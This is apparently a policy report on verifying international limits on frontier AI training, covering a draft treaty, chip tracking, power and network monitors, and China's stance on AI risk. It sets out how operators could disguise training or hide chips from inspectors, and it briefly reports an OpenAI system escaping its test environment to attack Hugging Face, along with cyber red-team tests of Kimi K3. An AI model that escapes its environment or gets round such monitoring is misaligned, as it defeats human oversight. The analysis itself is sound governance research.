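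Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before starting a large training run. If an international body grants the licences, a state gives up the right to decide alone what its companies may train, and it reveals in advance who is training what, where and on what scale. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Two of them, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, would require a licence for training above 10²⁵ operations and ban training above 10²⁷. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 and Grok 3 would both have needed a licence, but neither would have been banned. The European Union already places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that it relies on developers' self-reported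 figures.

The most ambitious proposals would halt work towards superintelligence. Each participating state would stop its companies from building more capable general models, open its data centres to foreign inspectors and restrict some scientific research.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The draft by Scher and colleagues is among the most detailed of these. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, and expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign such a treaty, and they describe its numbers as best guesses.

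The draft sorts training by the amount of computation:

| Computing operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and only with methods on an approved list |
| More than 10²³ for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Ban |
| More than 10²⁴ for a new model | Ban |

The upper limit on training compute is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about three times that amount to train, and GPT-5 took about 66 times that amount by Epoch AI's estimate. Before a training run in the middle band, the developer must hand over its training code and give supervised access to its data. The treaty's technical body can then request copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying behaviour.

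To make these limits enforceable, the draft treats chips much as nuclear treaties treat fissile material. It measures computing capacity in H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Each state has 120 days to find such clusters on its territory and submit a register of their location, type, number and serial numbers, and must update it every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before anyone moves the chips. Inspectors track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories that cannot be monitored must stop making them. Owners keep their chips and can keep running existing models, so chatbots and similar services would continue.

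The most unusual articles restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways of training across scattered sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis stays legal. Research is restricted because a cap on computation alone would stop working within a few years. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, below the level at which monitoring begins.

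An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the system. It appoints the head of the technical body and can add members, but it acts only when both members agree. Either member can veto the technical body's decisions. If a limit turns out to be dangerously loose, the head can tighten it at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

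Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, states may sabotage a project, seize chips or bomb a data centre, and the other parties promise not to treat a proportionate action as aggression. A party can leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or remove them from its territory, and it remains a possible target afterwards. The treaty therefore includes a form of mutual deterrence, with the same danger of a mistaken strike, although inspections should make mistakes less likely.

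Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, the world would forgo the benefits of more capable AI, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. The draft sets no end date for the restrictions, but its suggested conditions for lifting them include a research field with a record of solving alignment problems over several years. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is far below the 10% that Scher and colleagues use in their argument could reasonably decide that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits and still support licensing or alerts.

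### What inspectors can count

Compliance checks would naturally start with AI chips because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that states could track new chips starting at these few factories.

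Existing chips are harder to track. Using public sources, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings for only about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have entered China illegally.

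Whether a hidden site can be found depends on its size. The table combines the training times that Scher and colleagues calculate with the outward signs that Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

| Capacity in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Outward signs |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Very large building and power supply, difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | About 1.2 days | 10 megawatts of power and cooling plant unusual for the building's size |
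| 1,000 | About 12 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | About 117 days | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | About 2 years | Almost none |

The system has a gap around the middle of the table. A program that looks for data centres in satellite images found all the sites above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all those below. Yet a cluster of 1,000 chips, a tenth of that size, could complete a forbidden training run in under two weeks. Intelligence agencies can probably do better than public researchers, and people who build or staff a secret site may report it. But a state that tries to hide a site could conceal one with 10,000 chips or more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as the amount of computation needed for dangerous AI falls.

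### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to tell training from inference (running a finished model to answer users). Power use is one clue, because it rises and falls in a rhythm across the whole site when thousands of chips repeat the same step together during training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that detects this rhythm. It caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. The best of eight disguises, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the meter still caught at least 87% of the runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computation to train an equally good model.

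A sensor on the chip's own power supply gives more detail. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current a real chip draws during permitted work, then looked for departures from that pattern. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. But if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the "permitted" pattern, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a fault.

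Network traffic can be used as an independent check on compliance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that records a time-stamped fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but altered data would not match it. The operator must later show that the work it declared produces matching traffic. Harack and colleagues propose making such comparisons in a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. Automatic checks would run there on the operator's secret data, and only the result would be released.

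Other proposals put the check inside the chip, for example as a meter that counts operations. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones most useful for a treaty are the least mature. On the estimates he cites, chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. Countries would also struggle to trust the chips, because no one can inspect the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. American rules already require some chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing, and a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Chinese concern that these chips could be tampered with or fitted with back doors. Devices outside the chip avoid some of this problem because they can use simple, older components that both sides can examine. Harack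 and colleagues think these devices could be ready after as little as several months of focused work.

Engineers have begun to build tools for checking compliance. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company is using a rack of Nvidia chips to test a system that repeats some of the declared computation and checks whether the results match, and the start-up Lucid Computing has a government-funded team trying to defeat its equipment. These pilots are still far from covering a country's data centres.

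*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that governments need not wait for any of this. American and Chinese inspectors could be stationed inside each other's AI companies and read their messages, code and computing logs, most of which the companies already record. This would probably catch large violations at known laboratories, and it would let inspectors check things that power meters cannot measure, such as whether AI systems are designing their successors. It would also show a rival nearly everything. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can steal these secrets anyway, but a permanent right of access would reveal more than theft does, without the risk, and armed forces that rely on the same companies would object. Governments can therefore use this crude, intrusive method now or wait some years for more discreet ones to be developed.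 Harack and colleagues say that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing robustly while protecting secrets, but expect that they could within five years if they tried hard.

### What remains hard to see

Research ideas leave less evidence than chips do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored. Many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so researchers would eventually need a larger, more visible cluster to test them. Even so, checking compliance with a research ban would depend mainly on people.

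Scher lists 28 ways to check on AI researchers, including interviews, auditors inside companies, automated code review, and rewards and asylum for whistleblowers. He estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough to keep track of. He guesses that a legal ban would cut the effort devoted to such research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. These checks become less effective as AI systems do more of the research, because people can copy an AI researcher and run it in secret, and an offer of asylum would not lead it to report them.

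Training spread over many small sites is another weak point, because no single site has to look suspicious. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will learn to train this way with little loss of efficiency. The draft treaty therefore bans research into such methods. Model weights are also hard to recall once they have been stolen or published. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the treaty's upper limit, and many of them are open-weight. A treaty can still restrict the large number of chips needed to improve such models substantially or run them on a large scale.

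### One data centre under the treaty

Suppose an American company runs a data centre with the capacity of 20,000 H100s in a third country that has joined the treaty. The site draws about 20 megawatts. At full use it could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours.

The host government declares the site within 120 days and lists the chips. Inspectors compare the list with the manufacturer's sales records, satellite images and electricity bills. If the company bought 20,000 chips but the government listed only 19,000, someone has to explain where the other 1,000 are.

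The inspectors then enter the building, check serial numbers, and install seals, cameras, power sensors and a network recorder. To protect the baseline, they choose which work runs while they record it. After that, the company serves its customers as before, and the inspectors rerun a random sample of its declared work to see whether the results match.

A year later the company begins to train a new model in short bursts between customers' requests. In Kimpson's experiment, the power sensor detected all 188 episodes of such training, typically after three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if separate sensors on 20,000 chips behaved the same way, they would raise more than 2,000 false alarms an hour. The inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once and compare them with the network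 records. Training a large model at one site requires many chips, so that comparison should reveal it.

The company's better option is to report 1,000 of its chips as broken and truck them to a warehouse. The treaty counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so the next count would come up 1,000 short. Inspectors would have about 12 days from the move before the warehouse could finish a forbidden run, so if they count the chips only every 90 days, they may well be too late.

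If the inspectors suspect the warehouse and want to search it, the draft requires the host country to open it within 24 hours of a decision by the Executive Council. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States could block a search that would embarrass an American company, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. Each country's intelligence services could still investigate, and a refusal would itself arouse suspicion, but the two governments with the most to hide could never be searched against their will. This gives some support to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, which argues that China has a record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent enforcement. Better sensors would not fix this weakness, but a different voting rule might, such as one that denied a vote to the government under suspicion.

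### How long a warning lasts

Detection is useful only if it comes early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how the time available to respond could shrink during a pause. In its example, the follower starts six months behind the leader and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months. A shorter warning time requires closer monitoring, which costs more, and in the example the cost exceeds what a country gains by cooperating after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

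These figures come from assumed costs and benefits, so the mechanism matters more than the exact dates. In Plan A, a scenario from the research group AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, far longer than 18.9 months. Gan assumes that computing capacity keeps doubling every six months, but the draft treaty allows the Executive Council to cap the production of new chips. A cap would slow this growth but also leave fewer chips for permitted uses.

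### Would such an agreement be unprecedented?

Three older treaties show how states have handled comparable problems.

| Treaty | What it required | How states checked | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five nuclear powers keep their weapons but promise not to spread them and to negotiate disarmament; all other members forgo them | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in the states without weapons | Opened for signature in 1968, in force in 1970, permanent since 1995 |
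| Biological Weapons Convention | No one develops, makes or stores biological weapons | No inspectorate; voluntary declarations and a review every five years | Opened in 1972, in force in 1975 |
| Montreal Protocol | Phase-out of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Reports on production and trade, alongside independent measurements of the atmosphere | Agreed in 1987, in force in 1989; general phase-out of the main chemicals complete in 2010 |

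Nuclear safeguards are the closest model for inspecting data centres. The IAEA monitors more than 700 facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Ansari argues that AI hardware should meet the same standard, which requires that tampering leave evidence, not that it be impossible. Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites, and its full extent became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. This failure led the agency to adopt a stronger model agreement in 1997, which gave inspectors wider access to undeclared activities. Inspectors under an AI agreement would also struggle to detect undeclared activities, and there would be less time to fix the problem.

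The Biological Weapons Convention shows how hard it can be to enforce a research ban. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats and feared they would expose secrets of its companies and biodefence programme. Inspections of AI laboratories raise both concerns. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gives members the right to have any suspected site inspected at short notice, but Scher notes that no member has ever used it.

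The Montreal Protocol succeeded under easier conditions than an AI agreement would face. A few companies made the chemicals, substitutes became available, members restricted trade with outsiders, and poorer countries received an extra ten years to comply and a fund to help cover the cost. Cheating could also be detected from air samples, whereas a secret training run releases nothing into the air that identifies it. In 2018 scientists reported from such samples that someone was again emitting a banned chemical, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

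Most individual parts of an AI agreement therefore have a precedent, even limits between two hostile powers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest parallel is perhaps the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, which led to hundreds of on-site inspections between Washington and Moscow. However, that treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation. The draft on superintelligence would require states to find and declare their chips within 120 days after it takes effect.

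A halt would require an unprecedented combination of measures. States would have to ban something nobody has yet built, control hardware that ordinary businesses use every day, restrict civilian science, and keep revising the limits as methods improve. The same chips can produce a more capable model each year, whereas a kilogram of plutonium is no more dangerous now than it was in 1970. The halt would also have to work without exception, because a single superintelligence anywhere would defeat the treaty, according to Scher and colleagues, who proposed it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, counts as a success although India, Pakistan and Israel obtained nuclear weapons without joining it and North Korea left it to do so. Incident alerts and shared tests have precedents and do not have to work without exception.

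### Haves and have-nots

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 count as nuclear powers. India refused to sign because it considered this discriminatory. Many states that did sign complain that they have honoured their commitments and accepted inspections, while the five have kept their arsenals despite promising to negotiate disarmament.

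The draft treaty on superintelligence avoids the most obvious form of this inequality, because the ban also applies to the United States and China. They would give up more than anyone else, since no other country is close to building what the treaty forbids. Members of the Executive Council also pay its regular budget.

Control of the system would also be unequal. To train a medium-sized model, a Brazilian laboratory would have to show its code and data to American and Chinese inspectors and then get their written permission. The American and Chinese governments, but not Brazil's, would receive everything the technical body learned. India could propose an amendment, but the Council could ignore it, and any amendment the Council adopted would bind India without its consent. Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA's governing board, but that board has 35 members, drawn from every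 region.

The draft would also preserve the lead of countries that already have advanced AI. Companies could keep running models trained before the treaty, including many above the new limit, but nobody else could train an equivalent from scratch. Countries without such models would have to rent them or use freely downloadable ones. Advanced chip-making equipment could move between members only if the United States and China both agreed. A government that considers home-grown AI a matter of independence would see this as very similar to the nuclear bargain.

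Scher and colleagues defend the small Council because two members can decide quickly and no agreement could survive if either opposed it. Sun also says that no global framework can work without both countries, but denies that their cooperation is meant to create a "G2" that governs everyone else. Neither argument requires denying other states a vote. The Council could add members from other regions, inspectors could come from many countries, and an independent panel could hear appeals. Another remedy, modeled on the Montreal Protocol, would have the countries that benefited first help pay for the restraint of those that come later. For AI, that support could include guaranteed access to existing models and computing power. These changes would slow decisions and give more governments access to sensitive information.

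### What fails without other states

Two powers could exchange alerts, compare tests or renounce certain cyberattacks on their own, but controlling chips by tracking them from the factory requires cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. China does not recognise Taiwan as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA, which inspects Taiwanese nuclear sites although Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

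States that host foreign data centres, including those in the Gulf, matter just as much. Only the host can admit inspectors, order the electricity company to share its records or permit surveillance flights. If a host stayed outside the agreement, an American or Chinese company could move its forbidden work there. The draft would deny such a country new chips, but this would not affect the chips already there, and sanctions or an attack would be a poor substitute for the host's cooperation.

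A pause between only the two leading countries would not last long either. Scher and colleagues expect that developers elsewhere would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. The limits would then have to apply to countries that had no part in setting them.

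## Where does China stand on the risks of advanced AI?

Limits on frontier AI would achieve little without China, so their success depends heavily on whether people there think the danger is real. Views differ among the country's leaders, regulators, laboratories and scientists. Official statements can also be ambiguous, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who promises "safe" AI may mean a model that terrorists cannot misuse, or a chatbot that will not criticise the Communist Party.

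### What the leaders say

China's government set out its position on international AI governance in the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the initiative's calls for a testing system based on levels of risk, United Nations discussions about an international institution to govern AI, and public access to AI on open-source terms. In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which names deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control" as dangers of the most advanced models.

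Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) explains that safety is one of many subjects in the plan's thirteen points, alongside computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, wrote in a *Special Edition* of its newsletter that the plan's safety proposals were detailed but their implementation was unclear.

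Xi Jinping then took up the subject himself. In January 2026, during a discussion of future technologies in general, he warned the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, about loss of control. On 17 July he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that made safety one of its four themes. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he wanted AI to remain "always under human control". He also called for new laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

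Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that the speech contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control of AI specifically. "Loss of control" probably means AI systems that malfunction or misbehave. The older term in Chinese AI policy, "controllable", can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati still found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the way that safety researchers abroad do. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, used a broader idea of human control that included preserving people's judgement and power.

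Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group pointed out that Xi gave AI safety a prominent place in the speech, while Chinese leaders used to mention it near the end of their remarks, if at all. Lu thinks officials saw the dangers of foundation models as distant while Chinese models lagged, and take them more seriously now that those models are close to the frontier. Lu leaves open whether the change is opportunistic.

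The same speech encouraged open-source AI and urged countries not to stretch national security too far, a complaint aimed at American restrictions. Xi did not say which should take priority when openness and control conflict. Two months earlier, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* had said that AI safety was much higher on Beijing's agenda than before, but the government had not yet decided what it thought. By September, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter, the country's AI regulator was also warning of loss of control and of AI's use in biology.

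### What the rules require

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, but its binding rules mainly concern the content that chatbots produce for the public. The central regulation, the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, covers services offered to people in China. Developers assess their own models and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures do not cover models that a company uses only in its own laboratory, although loss of control could begin there.

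The detailed requirements come from a standards committee, TC260. In its 2024 text, the committee tells providers to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. Content that incites people to subvert state power is high on its list of risks. Wasil and Durgin also found a sentence on long-term risks, in which the committee tells providers to be cautious with models that can deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves. The drafters evidently knew of these dangers, but the sentence sets no threshold at which a developer would have to stop.

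Guidance on extreme risks goes further than the law. TC260 issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025 and 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) compares the first version to a declaration of principles. That version listed AI that develops self-awareness beyond human control among the technology's indirect effects, along with job losses and heavy electricity use. The second version added a warning that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) welcomed this as a significant development but found the remedy unsatisfying, because the framework proposed only better assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others.

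China's parliament has not passed a general AI law. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led one of the expert drafts, says the government has not abandoned legislation and may instead add AI provisions to many existing laws. One such law, the revised Cybersecurity Law, has an AI clause that creates no new binding duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, may come sooner. An official report has proposed eight. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), they mostly address problems such as data leaks, but also cover limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

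None of these binding rules requires developers to prove, before release, that a model cannot escape its operators' control or help someone build a biological weapon. The talk *AI Policy in China* pointed out in about 2024 that regulators could add such tests to the assessments companies already file, which would not require a new law. China therefore already has an administrative system that could regulate dangerous models, but so far it has used that system mainly to control speech.

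### Who tests the models

Several organisations share the work that a single AI safety institute does in Britain.

| Body | Who runs it | What it does | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | The party and the state | Regulates public AI services | Can require companies to file assessments |
| TC260's AI Safety Working Group | Zhou Bowen, with deputies from state security, police and telecoms bodies | Drafts technical standards | Sets standards that regulators can enforce or leave voluntary |
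| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | The state | Tests models and issues certificates | Invites companies to register for tests |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Zhou Bowen | Builds and tests advanced models | No known right to inspect other companies' unreleased models |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Zeng Yi | Classifies frontier risks and designs tests for them | Advisory |
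| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | A network of institutions | Represents Chinese safety work abroad | No regulatory power |

CnAISDA began in February 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Paul Triolo, one of four experts writing in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues), thinks foreigners spent too long looking for a single Chinese institute. He says Shanghai is building the technical tools for testing, while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for and why.

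The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the most capable evaluator, because it trains large models itself and runs OpenCompass, a system that compares hundreds of benchmarks. But it also competes with the companies whose models it would judge. Triolo found little public evidence that it could demand a rival's model before release, or that a bad result would automatically affect regulatory approval. Zhou Bowen's second post, as chair of the TC260 group, gives him a route to influence. He has chaired the group since its first meeting in March 2026, when he asked members to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026).

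Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes how, in both China and the United States, officials who could block the release of an AI system often cannot evaluate it. In China, the internet regulator, several economic ministries, the security services and the armed forces all have a stake in AI safety. A foreign government that reached an understanding with one of them could not assume that the others would act on it.

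State experts also disagree about how urgent the extreme risks are. One major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of AGI but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the same think tank tested coding models and found that most had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Many Chinese officials likewise put misuse first and loss of control later.

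### What the laboratories do

Chinese developers have published much less about catastrophic risk than their leading Western competitors. METR, an American group that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with frontier safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Such a policy sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The twelve include Naver from South Korea and G42 from the UAE, but no Chinese company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) likewise shows frameworks for five American developers and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

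At the 2024 summit in Seoul, developers from several countries, including China, pledged to publish safety frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had done so by 2025, although compliance was uneven elsewhere too. Chinese companies also made domestic commitments through CAICT, but DeepSeek did not join the second round. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, however, worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing frontier risks and published test results alongside it.

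Alvin Wang Graylin, who spoke to people in the industry at the 2026 conference, reports that laboratories generally treat safety as complying with government rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Several people he met argued that American chip controls make this worse, because a laboratory short of compute will test less thoroughly. This is plausible, but companies that want more chips also have an interest in making the argument.

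The West's lead over China on AI safety is smaller than a count of published policies suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company a grade above C− for its preparations against existential risk. It also criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. The institute is a campaigning organisation and grades strictly. Still, although Western companies have given outsiders more to check than Chinese companies have, they have not shown that they would pause if they needed to.

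China showed signs of change in 2026. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, spoke publicly about AGI and the need for safety evaluation, as Xiao notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October that ByteDance had set up a safety department and that Moonshot AI had restricted the use of its Kimi models for offensive hacking. These are first steps, and we can learn little from a new department until it delays or changes a product.

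### How close Kimi K3 came to the frontier

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day it became the first Chinese model to overtake Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular ranking for coding the visible parts of websites. In August, Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) put it third on a broader index, behind two Claude models.

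Hacking tests showed a larger gap. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing bodies gave K3 a simulated company network to attack. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, the best American models reached step 28.5, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, reached step 11. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven.

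The testers also asked the models to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious kind of success lets an attacker run any code on the target's machine. The best American models achieved this in about 20 cases and K3 in none. These results were preliminary and came from a small set of tests, and the simulated network had no defenders. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but did not need to do this for K3 because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

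Weak safeguards matter more when anyone can download a model, as they can with K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 27 July. K3 is not the only Chinese model with weak safeguards. *Red Lines*, a Center for a New American Security study of seven Chinese developers, cites a finding that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

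The gap in hacking ability also appears to be closing. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) ranked close to American models. Z.ai presented it as a tool for defenders and said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it also held back the weights for a time because of the risk of cyberattacks. Z.ai gave up some of the attention it seeks from openness by staging the release, so this is better evidence of concern than a pledge would be.

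### Why Beijing allows open weights

China censors chatbots but lets companies release open-weight models, which it can never recall. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could stop these releases, so its officials must not have considered the risk of K3, one such model, unacceptable. Open models win users, customers and goodwill abroad. They also help China, which is short of chips, because other organisations supply the computers to run them.

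Security officials have their own reasons to like open-weight models. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that ministries, banks and the armed forces can run them offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little, because few people have enough computing power to threaten China with a model of this size. But attackers can rent computers, and researchers cited by Axios found that hackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

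Webster does not expect fear of dissidents to end the policy, because the state already monitors the internet so closely that it could easily trace anyone using AI to organise a protest. A serious cyberattack on China, or a demonstration that a model could help design a pathogen, would be more likely to end it. Officials may also feel they have time, because if American models stay about six months ahead, Americans should meet the worst surprises first. Something like this happened in 2026, when an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The American lead protects China only if Americans notice and disclose the danger, and if the danger does not cause immediate, irreversible harm.

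Chinese scholars have proposed stricter limits. Chen Bing of Nankai University would let developers release basic models after a simple filing, require a security assessment for frontier models, and keep the most sensitive technology closed or nearly closed. Huang Li would bar developers from publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Huang's rule might well have prevented the release of K3's weights.

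The government has moved more cautiously. The commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Concordia AI concluded in its October 2026 newsletter that China's new export controls on AI did not mean the end of open-weight models.

### What scientists and advisers argue

Prominent Chinese scientists were discussing extreme risks well before Xi did. In a 2024 study, Wasil and Durgin searched for public statements by experts and officials in the US and China. They found that computer scientists at Peking University had written that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default be catastrophic. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University compared AI to nuclear technology and suggested that it might have been better never to discover uranium. Zeng Yi asked why a superintelligence should treat people kindly if people do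 not treat other forms of life kindly.

The study shows that such views existed among influential people, but not how common they were. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged the risks and did not try to measure disagreement. They describe the Chinese scholars who spoke of existential risk as an influential minority. Research output gives some further evidence. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety and identified 11 groups that produced a large share of them.

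Several senior Chinese scientists have also endorsed specific demands. Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and HongJiang Zhang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed a statement with Western colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. It warned that unsafe AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". An earlier statement from the same series called for governments to set red lines and shut down any system that crossed them.

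Chinese foreign policy advisers tend to approach AI risk through relations between states. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. A month earlier, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a return to official AI talks with Washington. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) collects their views and those of other specialists, and stresses that these views influence the debate but do not represent government policy.

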